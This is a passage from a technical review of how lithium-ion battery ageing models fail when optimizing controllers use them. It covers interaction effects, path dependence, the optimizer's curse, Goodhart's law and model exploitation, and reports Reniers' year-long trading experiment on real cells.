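Many ageing models, including Naumann and colleagues' formula for cycle ageing, multiply the effects of different conditions. If doubling the C-rate adds 20% to the wear at one depth of discharge, it adds 20% at every other depth. Such a formula cannot represent a battery in which a higher C-rate increases wear in deep cycles but reduces it in shallow ones.

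Real cells can show such reversals. Van Vlijmen, Lam and colleagues (2025) cycled 359 commercial cells under 207 protocols for *Aging matrix visualizes complexity of battery aging across hundreds of cycling protocols*. Each protocol combined six settings, including the currents in two stages of charging, the discharge current and the upper and lower voltage limits. Currents ranged from 0.2C to 3C. The test chamber stayed at 25 °C throughout, yet the cells lasted from 44 to 994 equivalent full cycles before their capacity fell to 80% of its nominal value.

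The researchers first tried the traditional analysis, changing one setting while holding the others constant, on three groups of cells with different constant settings. Raising the upper charging voltage appeared harmful, neutral or helpful depending on the group, and so did raising the discharge current. A laboratory that tested only one group would have found a clear trend, but a model fitted to that trend would have been wrong for some cells with other settings.

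They then trained a machine-learning model on all six settings and calculated how much each contributed to its predictions. The current in the first stage of charging mattered most for lifetime, followed by the current in the second stage. The lower voltage limit also mattered. Van Vlijmen and colleagues suggest that high charging currents cause plating, and that a low voltage limit makes more use of the silicon in the negative electrode, which degrades faster than graphite. They present both as hypotheses to check by opening cells. They say that a different battery chemistry or range of operating conditions would require new data and retraining.

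The 359 cells were spread over 207 protocols, fewer than two per protocol on average, so some of the apparent reversals may come from differences between individual cells. Other experiments make it unlikely that all of them do. Attia, Bills and colleagues review two experiments in which faster discharge had opposite effects. Omar and colleagues found that it made the knee appear earlier, while Keil and colleagues eliminated a knee by raising the discharge rate from 1C to 2C. Heat is a likely reason for the first result, since the surface of the fast-discharging cells reached 55 °C. The second may have occurred because faster cycles take less time, so the cells undergo less calendar ageing per cycle.

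Similarly, the more hours of the day a cell spends cycling, the fewer it spends ageing at rest. In *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries*, Madabattula (2026) simulated a cell that completes one cycle a day and then rests, under 81 combinations of temperature, C-rate, depth of discharge and resting charge. The physics-based model includes film growth, plating and loss of material from both electrodes. At 25 °C and 40 °C, a cell that cycled at 0.3C and rested at full charge aged faster with cycles of 50% depth than with cycles of 90%, but at 10 °C it aged faster with the deeper cycles.

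A cycle of 90% depth takes six hours at 0.3C, while one of 50% takes about three hours and twenty minutes. The cell with the shallower cycle therefore spends longer each day at full charge, where the film grows quickly if the cell is warm. At 10 °C the film grows slowly, and the mechanical damage from deep cycles matters more. Which cycle is worse also depends on the C-rate and the charge level at which the cell rests. At 0.1C the shallower cycle was worse even at 10 °C, and when the cell rested at 10% charge the deeper cycle was worse at all three temperatures.

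These results all come from simulation. Madabattula adjusted the model to give 500 cycles at 25 °C, as on the manufacturer's data sheet, and to reproduce broad patterns from earlier experiments, but left comparing its lifetime predictions with measurements to future work. The exact temperature at which the effect reverses may well differ in a real cell. The underlying competition is easier to believe, because a battery spends less time at rest when it spends more time cycling.

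A rule used by a controller, such as "shallow cycles cause little ageing", needs to state the conditions under which it holds. The rule may be correct for a battery that sits idle nearly empty but wrong for one that sits idle full, and a controller can move a battery from one case to the other by changing when it charges.

### Variables that the model leaves out

A model that includes every interaction between its inputs can still fail if an important input is missing. Tests at constant current make a missing input easy to overlook. If every test cell discharges at a steady rate, the data cannot show whether short bursts with the same average current would do more or less damage.

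In *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime*, Geslin, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how the pattern of discharge affects battery lifetime. According to Stanford University (2024), where the work took place, they cycled 92 commercial cells for more than two years. Some cells discharged at constant current, while others followed simple repeating pulses, recorded city driving, or artificial profiles derived from driving data. The team compared profiles with the same average current and voltage window, and measured lifetime to 85% of capacity.

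The dynamic profiles gave up to 38% more equivalent full cycles than constant current. A model that takes only average current and voltage limits as inputs would predict the same life for all the profiles in a comparison. If fitted to the constant-current cells, it would have predicted a life more than a quarter too short for the best profile. The erratum that Geslin and colleagues (2025) later published only corrects the unit of a driving distance from miles to kilometres.

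The 38% is a maximum, and part of it may come from shallower cycles. A strong pulse can bring a cell to its lower voltage limit early, so cells with the same voltage window can differ in depth of discharge. At the lower currents, depth correlated with lifetime, which the researchers interpret as a sign of wear in the silicon. But the paper's supplement shows that among cells with nearly equal depths, lifetimes still differed from those under constant current by up to 28% at an average rate of C/10 (a tenth of 1C) and by up to 22% at C/5. So the shape of the discharge seems to matter apart from its depth. A machine-learning analysis pointed to slow current pulses and to ageing that comes simply with time.

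Cells that cycled at constant current with a rest in each cycle also degraded faster when they rested at a higher charge. The length of the rest has a less consistent effect. Attia, Bills and colleagues cite one experiment in which cutting the rests from 15 minutes to 10 seconds delayed the knee, and another in which longer rests delayed it. When they plotted the first experiment's curves against estimated time instead of cycles, the curves became much more alike, so much of the damage probably depended on time. In the second, the longer rests may have given plated lithium time to move back into the graphite. A model without rests as an input misses both effects, and a model with a single coefficient for rests gets one of them wrong.

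The timing of the charging current can affect ageing over intervals as short as a few seconds. Frenander, Jutsell Nilsson and Thiringer (2026) compared steady charging with square pulses in *Extending battery lifetime by pulsed charging*. Pulses above 100 millihertz (one every ten seconds) reduced capacity loss by about 50%. A controller that plans in half-hour steps would use the same average current for both.

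*Durability effects of high frequency pulse charging* (Frenander, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a project report from the same Swedish university, describes tests on 54 cells at frequencies from one pulse every 100 seconds to 125 pulses a second. The benefit levelled off above one pulse every 10 seconds. Measurements of the cells' voltage curves suggested that pulses mainly protect the negative electrode, perhaps by reducing plating, but the team did not open any cells to check. *Unravelling the Mechanism of Pulse Current Charging* (Guo, 2024) gives this explanation some support, reporting that lithium enters the graphite more evenly when the current is pulsed.

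It would be premature, however, for an ageing model to assume that pulsed current extends battery life. Frenander, Singh and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about which frequencies help. Some found that middle frequencies might do harm, and others that high frequencies had little or no effect. In their own tests, cells that received current for a quarter of the time kept 95% of their capacity after 300 cycles, compared with 80% for cells that received it for half the time. But the shorter pulses had to be stronger, which brought the cells to their voltage limit sooner and lowered the average current, so the gentler ageing may be due to slower charging rather than the pulse pattern.

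Researchers chose these profiles or recorded them from drivers, and none came from an optimizer. The profiles still produced large differences that the usual inputs of an ageing model would not explain.

### The order of loads

The virtual-time method describes a worn battery with one number, the capacity lost so far, so it ignores the order of loads. The two invented cells above both have about 92% of their capacity after 280 cycles, but one has 520 cycles left before it reaches 80% and the other has 120. Two of Madabattula's simulated cells were also both at about 88% after four years, and their remaining lives were very different.

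If a cell's present capacity doesn't determine its future ageing, the order of loads can matter, which is called path dependence. Liu and colleagues tested this with temperature in a pair of experiments described in *Degradation path indicators for lithium-ion batteries* (Ramasubramanian, Plank and colleagues, 2025). They cycled one group of cells at −10 °C and then at 50 °C, and the other group in the reverse order. They switched temperatures when the cells had 80% to 90% of their capacity left and ended the tests at 70%.

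A path-independent model makes a definite prediction here. Let $T_1$ be the life of a cell that stays at the first temperature throughout, and $T_2$ the life of one that stays at the second. If the cell switches temperature after a loss of $Q_s$ and the test ends at a loss of $Q_{\text{end}}$, the virtual-time method with a single exponent $z$ gives a life of

$$T = w\,T_1 + (1-w)\,T_2, \qquad w = \left(\frac{Q_s}{Q_{\text{end}}}\right)^{1/z}$$

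If the switch comes at 15% loss, life ends at 30% loss and ageing follows the square-root law, $w$ is 0.25. Because $w$ always lies between 0 and 1, the predicted life must fall between $T_1$ and $T_2$.

The cells that started hot and finished cold aged more slowly than cells that stayed at either temperature. The formula cannot produce this result with any choice of rates, because a weighted average always lies between the numbers it averages. In the cells that started cold, Liu and colleagues found that leftover plated lithium could speed up film growth once the cells were hot. When they dissected cells, they found that film growth and plating interact in complicated ways and use up electrolyte.

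Most batteries never spend months at −10 °C and then months at 50 °C, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary service. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also criticise such studies for choosing their conditions and switching points somewhat arbitrarily, and they note that path dependence does not always appear. Whether it appears may depend on how severe the conditions are, for example on the C-rate.

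Thoroughly testing how the order of conditions affects ageing would be expensive, because 24 sets of conditions already give 24 × 23 = 552 ordered pairs. Ramasubramanian and colleagues looked for a way to choose among them. They cycled 48 small commercial cells, two for each of 24 combinations of temperature and C-rate, and measured capacity, resistance and the estimated losses of lithium and electrode material. A clustering algorithm sorted the results into three operating regimes, which are groups of conditions in which similar damage dominates. Microscope images of the negative electrodes and electrical measurements supported the division.

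Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose building test sequences from conditions in different regimes. Using one condition from each regime leaves only six ordered pairs to test. This shortcut depends on having found all the regimes, but the cells completed just 70 cycles in about 17 days, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer study might find more. A test this short could easily miss a mechanism that appears only after years, such as the hidden loss in the invented cells.

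Liu and colleagues' hot-then-cold cells did better than a path-independent law allows, and Geslin and colleagues' cells lasted longer than constant-current tests implied. A new pattern of use can therefore cause less wear than predicted as well as more, so a fixed safety margin on the predicted lifetime will be too large for some patterns and too small for others. These errors would partly cancel across a fleet of batteries if a controller picked untested patterns at random, but an optimizing controller tends to pick the patterns whose wear its model underestimates.

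## Why does an optimizer seek out a model's errors?

A schedule can score well with a controller because it causes little wear or because the ageing model underestimates its wear, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The more schedules the controller compares, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one ranked first because of an underestimate.

### The best-looking of many schedules

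*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated. The "winner's curse" in auctions works the same way. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

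Suppose that every schedule open to a battery truly costs 2% of its capacity a year. The ageing model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so about two thirds of its predictions lie between 1.5% and 2.5%. If the controller takes the schedule with the lowest predicted wear out of $n$, the prediction for that schedule will on average be

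$$2 - 0.5\,e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Schedules compared | Predicted loss per year | Predicted time to lose 20% | True time to lose 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 1.23% | 16 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 0.75% | 27 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 53 years | 10 years |

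The times assume a steady rate of loss. All the schedules are equally good here, so the search only makes the forecast more optimistic. Optimizers also often choose among far more than a thousand schedules. A battery that can charge, discharge or sit idle in each of 48 half hours has $3^{48}$, or about $8 \times 10^{22}$, possible daily schedules, although its limits on stored energy rule many of them out.

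The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic and makes the effect look larger than it is. Two schedules that differ by half an hour of charging will have almost the same error. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, we can split each error into a part that all schedules share and an individual part with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Only the individual part affects which schedule looks best. With $\rho = 0.75$, its standard deviation is 0.25 points, and the best-looking of 100 schedules has a predicted loss of 1.37% a year, compared with 0.75% with independent errors. The shared part can still make every prediction too high or too low, but selection doesn't bias it. The effect should therefore be weaker when a controller compares similar schedules within one operating regime than when it compares schedules from several regimes, where the model's errors are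 less correlated.

A real controller also weighs revenue. At the illustrative price of £50,000 per percentage point of capacity, underestimating a schedule's capacity loss by 0.5 points a year makes it look £25,000 a year cheaper. The controller will therefore choose that schedule over one that causes the same loss but is predicted correctly, even if the second earns £20,000 a year more.

### Wear that costs the controller nothing

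Random errors make a model overestimate the wear from some schedules and underestimate it for others, and an optimizer tends to choose the underestimated ones. When a model leaves out a cause of wear, the controller doesn't need to compare many schedules to find one whose wear is underestimated. The objective contains no penalty for using the battery in the harmful way, so the controller can do so freely.

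Many studies of battery trading use a linear ageing model that assigns a cost only to throughput, the total energy passing through the battery, sometimes with an extra cost for high power. According to Reniers, Mulder and Howey (2020), in *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models*, this model is popular because anyone can fit it from a cell's data sheet. The version they studied ignores calendar ageing and state of charge. They interpolated approximate losses for a common type of cell from a European dataset, getting 0.00042% of capacity per hour at rest fully charged and 0.0067% per full cycle.

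Take a battery that completes one full cycle a day and rests fully charged for 16 hours. Over a year these rates give

$$\text{rest: } 16 \times 365 \times 0.00042\% \approx 2.45\% \qquad \text{cycling: } 365 \times 0.0067\% \approx 2.45\%$$

The battery loses about 4.9% of its capacity a year, but a model that includes only ageing from throughput predicts half of that loss. At steady rates, the model predicts that the battery will take eight years to lose 20%, when it would take four.

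The omission also changes what the controller does. At £50,000 per point, each hour at full charge costs £21. A controller without this cost in its objective will charge the battery ten hours early to save £5 on electricity, although the extra hours at full charge cost £210, less whatever the battery would have lost while waiting empty. The optimization may therefore have caused the 16 hours at full charge. If an engineer had measured only two hours a day at full charge under the previous operator, the missing term would have seemed too small to matter.

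A model that leaves out one cause of ageing can still overestimate the total loss, because it may overestimate the effect of another cause. In Reniers and colleagues' year-long test on real cells, the linear model underestimated the loss on one schedule and overestimated it on another.

A model can also omit the effect of cycle depth. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) simulates home batteries whose wear grows with the depth of each cycle to the power 2.03. Under this law, one cycle of 50% depth does about twice as much damage as two cycles of 25%, but a charge for throughput is the same for both. On ten test days, a controller with only the throughput charge spent $28.52 on energy, three cents less than a controller that took depth into account, but it caused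 $1.29 of wear instead of $0.58.

The researchers scored both controllers with the depth-based law, so the comparison shows how the controllers perform if that law is right. The law omits calendar ageing, so even a controller that follows it perfectly incurs no penalty for leaving the battery full.

### The controller changes the mix of duty cycles

Engineers usually judge an ageing model by its average error over a set of test cells. That average depends on how common each kind of duty cycle is in the tests, and a controller can change the mix completely. In machine learning, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the cases it is applied to is called distribution shift. The shift often has an outside cause, such as a change in the weather, but here the controller causes it by acting on the model's predictions.

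Suppose 99% of the schedules a controller could choose reduce a battery's capacity by 2% a year, and the model predicts this loss with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The other 1% charge the battery hard in the cold, which plates lithium and reduces capacity by 7% a year. The model predicts a loss of 1.5% for these schedules because it includes only film growth, which is slower at low temperature. The average size of the error over all schedules is less than 0.15 points, which most engineers would consider excellent.

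If the controller minimizes predicted wear, it picks a plating schedule whenever the schedules it compares include one. The chance of this is 10% with 10 schedules drawn at random and 63% with 100, and it is almost certain with 1,000. The expected true loss rises accordingly, from 2.5% to 5.2% to 7% a year. A wider search therefore makes the battery wear out faster, whereas in the earlier example it only made the forecast less accurate.

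Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that an optimizer can find a large error even in a model that is accurate on average. Their example has a single setting $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a maximum at $t_0$, just below 1, then drops to zero at $t = 1$. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all settings, fits a straight line through the origin. If $t_0$ is 0.99, the line's root-mean-square error is about 6% of the maximum. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer chooses $t = 1$, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the maximum and the true outcome is zero.

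Here, $t$ could represent the charging current, as a fraction of the permitted maximum, and the outcome could be lifetime profit, which collapses when plating begins. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a steep cliff is unlikely with one variable. They argue that with many variables the same failure can occur without a cliff, because a simple model can be wrong in far more places. A battery schedule has many variables because it includes a choice for every half hour.

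The analyst in this example can't find the mistake by refitting the line to fresh data or testing it on a separate sample, because every large sample drawn in the same way gives the same line. The error comes from the shape of the model, whereas Smith and Winkler's curse comes from random noise and would be revealed by a second, independent estimate. Analysts regularize more flexible models to keep them from fitting noise, but this pulls predictions towards zero or some other default where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues show that an optimizer can exploit this bias too. In an ageing model, the bias could make an unusually harsh duty cycle look fairly ordinary.

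They then tried a realistic case, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built a simulated population in which no assignment could do better than chance, and applied a published method that uses a predictive model both to choose and to evaluate the assignments. The method estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

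Studies commonly use a model to evaluate the decisions it produced. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model for the evaluation, and 35 used the same model for both optimization and evaluation. Battery studies often do this too, including the one by Xia and colleagues.

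### Model exploitation and Goodhart's law

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this problem model exploitation. In model-based reinforcement learning, an algorithm first learns a model of the real system from recorded data, then trains a policy, its rule for choosing actions, inside the model, which is cheaper and safer than training on the real system. *RENEW* (2026) calls exploitation the central vulnerability of this approach. The policy finds situations that the model predicts wrongly and collects high rewards there that the real system would not give. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), a robotics paper, likewise reports that policies typically exploit the model's inaccuracies and then perform poorly on the real machine.

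The idea is older than the name. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces talk of controllers "exploiting" uncertain models back to at least 1996, and says that the phrase "model exploitation" became established after papers by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and Janner and colleagues in 2019. It also offers a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

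$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

so that the model puts the pair in the wrong order. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable. If the controller can vary its policy continuously, then any model whose ranking differs from the true one must reverse at least one pair (leaving aside cases where every policy has the same value). This remains true if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

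A reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount, so the paper also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let $\delta$ be the model's greatest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. No reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ as long as the controller's effective planning horizon, in steps, is shorter than

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

Ruling out reversals larger than 1% of the greatest possible total requires a $\delta$ of about one in ten thousand for a two-day plan in half-hour steps, and about six in a hundred million for a ten-year plan. No ageing model is likely to meet the ten-year requirement. These requirements come from worst-case guarantees for simplified systems with a finite number of states, and a real model may do much better than its guarantee.

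Goodhart's law is a broader name for the same kind of failure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms, two of which apply directly to ageing models. The "regressional" form is the optimizer's curse, in which choosing a high score also means choosing a favourable error. In the "extremal" form, optimization pushes the system into a region where the relationship between the score and the real goal no longer holds.

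Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways the extremal form can arise, and both can occur in batteries. The model may be a simplification that was good enough in the observed region, like the formulas that multiply the effects of C-rate and depth. Or the underlying process may change, as when plating takes over from film growth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply. Engineers can estimate the size of the model's errors and allow for the optimizer's selection among them only within the tested domain, because they have no data outside it.

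### When the chosen schedule is still a good one

An inflated forecast doesn't prove that the controller chose badly. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimated value too optimistic, but the decision may still be the best one available. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments after an experiment, frames the point in terms of regret, the difference in value between the best option and the chosen one. Regret depends on which option the decision-maker picks, not on that option's estimated value.

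Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for a choice among three options with equally spaced true values. When the true values are identical, each option is equally likely to be picked, and the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 and the best option is picked 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the shortfall is 0.07 and the best option is picked 98% of the time. An optimizer can therefore choose well with a quite inaccurate model if the schedules' true values differ by much more than the model's errors.

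We can adapt the first battery example by letting the true wear vary between schedules. Suppose it averages $m = 2\%$ a year with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.5 points, the same as the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the model's errors. Given a prediction $V$, the expected true loss is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

The schedule with the lowest predicted loss out of 100 now has a predicted loss of 0.23% a year and an expected true loss of 1.1%. It is still a good choice because it nearly halves the average rate of wear, but the forecast is far too optimistic. It implies that the battery will take 88 years to lose 20%, when about 18 would be realistic. This formula is a simple case of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which combines each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. The correction works only if the analyst knows how large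 the errors are for these schedules, which is doubtful for a duty cycle that no laboratory has run.

Whether further searching keeps helping depends on how often very large errors occur. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for the case where the score becomes less informative at the top but the true goal keeps improving. This happens when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, as in the example above. The outcome is worse if the errors have a heavy tail, with extreme ones much more common than under a normal distribution. The highest scores then come mainly from errors, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how stronger optimization can go from useless to harmful as the tail gets heavier. The rare plating schedules in the invented example have a similar effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements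 of how common heavy tails are in practice, which would be useful for ageing models.

Errors that all schedules share are less harmful. If the model underestimates every schedule's loss by 0.5 points a year, the controller makes the same choices as it would with a perfect model, and only the predicted lifetime is wrong. If the model underestimates every loss by 30%, it still ranks schedules correctly by wear, but the controller gives wear too little weight relative to revenue. It will work the battery too hard, as if the price of wear had been cut from £50,000 to £35,000 per point.

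Limiting the search also helps. A controller choosing from a dozen schedules that engineers have already run on real cells has little room to exploit the model's errors, and a penalty for uncertain predictions can make it less likely to choose conditions far from the test data. Short plans may help too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a controller that plans inside a learned model on a simulated task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and found that its predicted rewards were close to those it received. The paper suggests this was probably because the plans were short and the controller replanned at every step.

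Replanning corrects a model's mistakes only if their consequences show up in the next measurement. When a pendulum swings too far, the error is measurable within a second. Replanning also corrects a battery controller's errors in state of charge, but wear takes months to show up in a capacity test. Until then, the controller starts each new plan from the same wrong figure for wear and is likely to favour the same kind of schedule again. A short planning horizon therefore protects much less against errors in an ageing model than the pendulum result might suggest.

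## What happened when optimized schedules were run on real batteries?

Measuring these errors requires running an optimizer's schedule on real cells until they lose a measurable amount of capacity. Reniers and colleagues did this for about a year with schedules for trading electricity. The doctoral thesis *Degradation-aware optimal control of grid-connected lithium-ion batteries* (Reniers, 2020) includes the experiment, gives results for each cell and describes what went wrong.

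### Three schedules on six cells

The researchers gave an optimizer the 2014 prices from Belgium's day-ahead market, which sets a price for each hour of the following day. With these prices available in advance, the optimizer planned a year of charging and discharging, two days at a time. It used two models of the battery. One was the linear model described earlier, which leaves out calendar ageing and state of charge. The other was a physics-based model that treats each electrode as a single spherical particle and simulates how lithium diffuses through the particle, how warm the cell gets and how fast the film grows on the graphite.

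Three of the resulting schedules were run on real cells. The revenue-only schedule used the linear model and put no price on wear. The linear profit schedule used the same model but subtracted the cost of wear from revenue. The physics-based schedule also subtracted the cost of wear, as predicted by the physics-based model.

Each schedule ran on two cells because the tester had only six channels. The cells were in a room at 25 °C, and the researchers measured their capacity once a month. They calculated revenue by multiplying the recorded power by the market price, without trading any electricity.

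The cells on the revenue-only schedule charged and discharged at about 1C for 40% of the time and rested either full or empty. Those on the linear profit schedule were also active for about 40% of the time, but at less than 0.5C on average. Those on the physics-based schedule were active for 60% of the time at about a third of 1C. They rested nearly empty and charged fully only when the price difference was large enough to pay for the extra wear.

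| Schedule | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Predicted revenue | Measured revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-only | 11.87% | 14.44% | €0.194 | €0.117 |
| Linear profit | 3.44% | 2.46% | €0.096 | €0.094 |
| Physics-based | 2.03% | 1.71% | €0.115 | €0.110 |

The losses are percentages of initial capacity after a year of trading, and the revenues are for a cell scaled to 10 watt-hours. The two cells on each schedule aged similarly. According to the thesis, the revenue-only cells lost 14.9% and 14.0%, the linear profit cells 2.44% and 2.47%, and the physics-based cells 1.77% and 1.65%. Cells on different schedules differed much more than cells on the same schedule, although two cells per schedule are too few to tell how much a larger batch would vary.

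The forecasts put the three schedules in the right order for wear. The revenue-only cells lost 22% more capacity than predicted, while the predictions for the two schedules that took wear into account were too high, by 40% and 19% of the measured loss. These overestimates don't rule out the optimizer's curse, because the models might overestimate wear even more for most of the schedules the optimizer rejected. Testing for that would require measurements on rejected schedules.

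Because of interruptions, the experiment took about 461 days to collect 347 days of good data. In three periods of a few days each, a mistake in the test procedure reversed the current. The researchers left those periods out of the revenue, but they could not remove the wear, so the measured losses include some ageing that the schedules did not cause.

After 2,200 hours of trading, or about three months, the cells on the linear profit and physics-based schedules had both lost about 0.4%. The difference between them appeared over the next nine months, so an operator comparing the schedules after three months would have seen no benefit from the better one.

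### Energy that the cells could not store

The largest error in the table is in revenue. The optimizer predicted that the revenue-only schedule would earn €0.194, 66% more than the €0.117 it would actually have earned.

The linear model assumes the battery accepts full power until it is full. In a real cell, the voltage rises during charging because of internal resistance and because lithium takes time to spread through the electrodes. At 1C, the cell therefore reaches its 4.2-volt limit before it is full. The tester then held the voltage there and let the current fall, so the cell stored less energy in the hour than the schedule assumed, leaving less to sell later.

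The optimizer exploited what the linear model left out. That model had no penalty for high power, so its best plan was to charge and discharge as fast as possible whenever prices allowed, and ignoring the voltage limits matters most at high power. The physics-based model includes those limits, and its revenue forecast was only about 5% too high.

Reniers could have caught most of the revenue error without testing any cells. Before the experiment, he replayed the schedules in a more detailed simulation that enforced the voltage limits. The simulation predicted revenue of €0.125 for the revenue-only schedule, and its forecasts for all three schedules were within 7% of the measured revenue.

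The replay was much less helpful for predicting wear. Its ageing model included plating, loss of electrode material and dissolution of the positive electrode as well as film growth. It predicted losses of 10.5%, 3.0% and 2.8% for the three schedules, compared with measured losses of 14.4%, 2.5% and 1.7%. For the revenue-only and physics-based schedules, these forecasts were further from the measurements than the optimizer's own. Adding more kinds of damage to a model does not necessarily make it more accurate, because the extra terms need coefficients that have to come from the same limited tests.

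### How the wear compared with laboratory tests

The researchers fitted both models to ageing data from an earlier European project that tested the same type of cell as the trading experiment, so a difference in cell type doesn't explain the errors in these forecasts. The simulations represented a smaller cell, and the researchers scaled the currents to match.

The thesis compares the trading cells with the closest laboratory tests. Laboratory cells that cycled between empty and full at 1C and 25 °C lost about 10% in 1,400 equivalent full cycles, while the revenue-only cells lost 14% in about the same number. Laboratory cells that cycled between 10% and 90% lost only about 1% in 380 cycles, while the linear profit cells lost almost 2.5% in 387 cycles over the same range.

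Calendar ageing is the likely reason. The laboratory cells completed their 380 cycles in 2,000 to 2,500 hours, while the linear profit cells took a year and were at rest for more than half of it. The physics-based cells, however, lost less capacity per cycle than those in any laboratory test. Estimates based on the wear per cycle in the closest laboratory test would therefore have been too low for the first two schedules and too high for the physics-based one.

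Reniers also tried a third model but did not test it on the real cells. To demonstrate the risk of borrowing a model, he took a semi-empirical ageing formula from another study without refitting it. It predicted such rapid wear at the start of the battery's life that the optimizer would hardly have used the battery. Even after he divided the predicted wear by five, the battery was active less than 6% of the time. An overestimate like this reduces revenue rather than capacity, and it can be hard to discover in service because a battery that rarely cycles provides little evidence about how much wear cycling causes.

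### How large were the profit errors?

Reniers and colleagues report that the physics-based model reduced the error in the predicted profit from 170% to 13%. They valued lost capacity at €330 per kilowatt-hour, so for each kilowatt-hour of battery, every percentage point of loss costs €3.30. The yearly profit per kilowatt-hour is then

$$\text{profit} = \text{revenue} - 3.30 \times \text{percentage points lost}$$

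The linear profit schedule had a predicted loss of €1.74 and a measured profit of €1.28, a difference of €3.02 or about 170% of the prediction. The physics-based schedule had a predicted profit of €4.78 and a measured profit of €5.39, a difference of €0.61 or 13%. Both results were better than predicted because the batteries aged more slowly than the models had forecast.

Percentages exaggerate the difference between the models' errors because the linear model's predicted result was close to zero. Its error was 13 times as large as the physics-based model's in percentage terms, but five times as large in money.

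The predicted loss of €1.74 is also odd. An idle battery costs nothing under the linear model, so an optimizer that maximises profit should never choose a schedule with a predicted loss. The thesis suggests an explanation, because it gives the predicted revenue for this schedule as €0.120 per 10 watt-hour cell, while the paper gives €0.096, 80% of that. The optimizer had planned to use the full range of charge, but in the experiment the researchers kept these cells between 10% and 90%. They seem to have reduced the revenue forecast to match but left the wear forecast at 3.44%.

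With the original revenue forecast, the predicted profit is about €0.63 per kilowatt-hour, and the error falls from €3.02 to €0.65, almost the same as the physics-based model's error. The 170% figure is therefore weak evidence that the physics-based model forecasts profit better.

The revenue-only schedule had by far the largest error, and neither percentage covers it. With the same price of wear, its predicted loss was about €20 per kilowatt-hour and its measured loss was about €36. Roughly half of the gap comes from the missing revenue and half from the extra wear.

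These results all depend on a low price for wear. Spreading the €330 over the 20 points a battery loses before retirement gives €16.50 per point, five times the price in the experiment. At that price, the linear profit schedule would have lost about €31 per kilowatt-hour and the physics-based one about €17. An optimizer given the higher price would have chosen gentler schedules, so trading would not necessarily have lost money. Reniers acknowledges the problem and suggests reading the results as describing a future with much cheaper batteries.

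### Did the better model produce the better schedule?

The cells on the physics-based schedule earned 17% more than those on the linear profit schedule and lost 31% less capacity. Both differences were measured, so they don't depend on any ageing forecast.

However, the schedules also had different charge limits, as only the linear profit cells had to stay between 10% and 90% charge. Reniers and colleagues imposed this limit because operators of real batteries often do the same, and because the physics-based model already penalises high charge levels. The limit reduced the energy that the linear profit cells could sell, and it probably reduced their wear too. The experiment fairly compares common practice with a more advanced method, but we can't tell how much of the 17% came from the better ageing model and how much from access to the full charge range.

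The physics-based model included only one ageing mechanism, film growth, which the earlier dissections had identified as the main cause of calendar ageing at 5 °C to 45 °C. Its schedule kept the cells at low charge and mostly at low power, and the room stayed at 25 °C, so plating was unlikely to matter much. The researchers conclude that their model extrapolated accurately to conditions far from those of standard tests, but their evidence comes from one schedule at one temperature. At a cold site, a controller using this model could have caused plating, which the model leaves out.

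The lifetimes in the paper are also much less certain than the measured losses. Reniers and colleagues assumed that the cells would go on losing capacity at a constant rate. This gives 1.4 years for the revenue-only schedule, about 8 years for the linear profit schedule and about 12 for the physics-based one. The revenue-only cells had already lost 14 of the 20 points, so their forecast covers only a short remaining period. The physics-based cells had lost less than a tenth of the capacity that a battery loses before it retires. If the loss grows as a power $z$ of time, the time to reach 20% is

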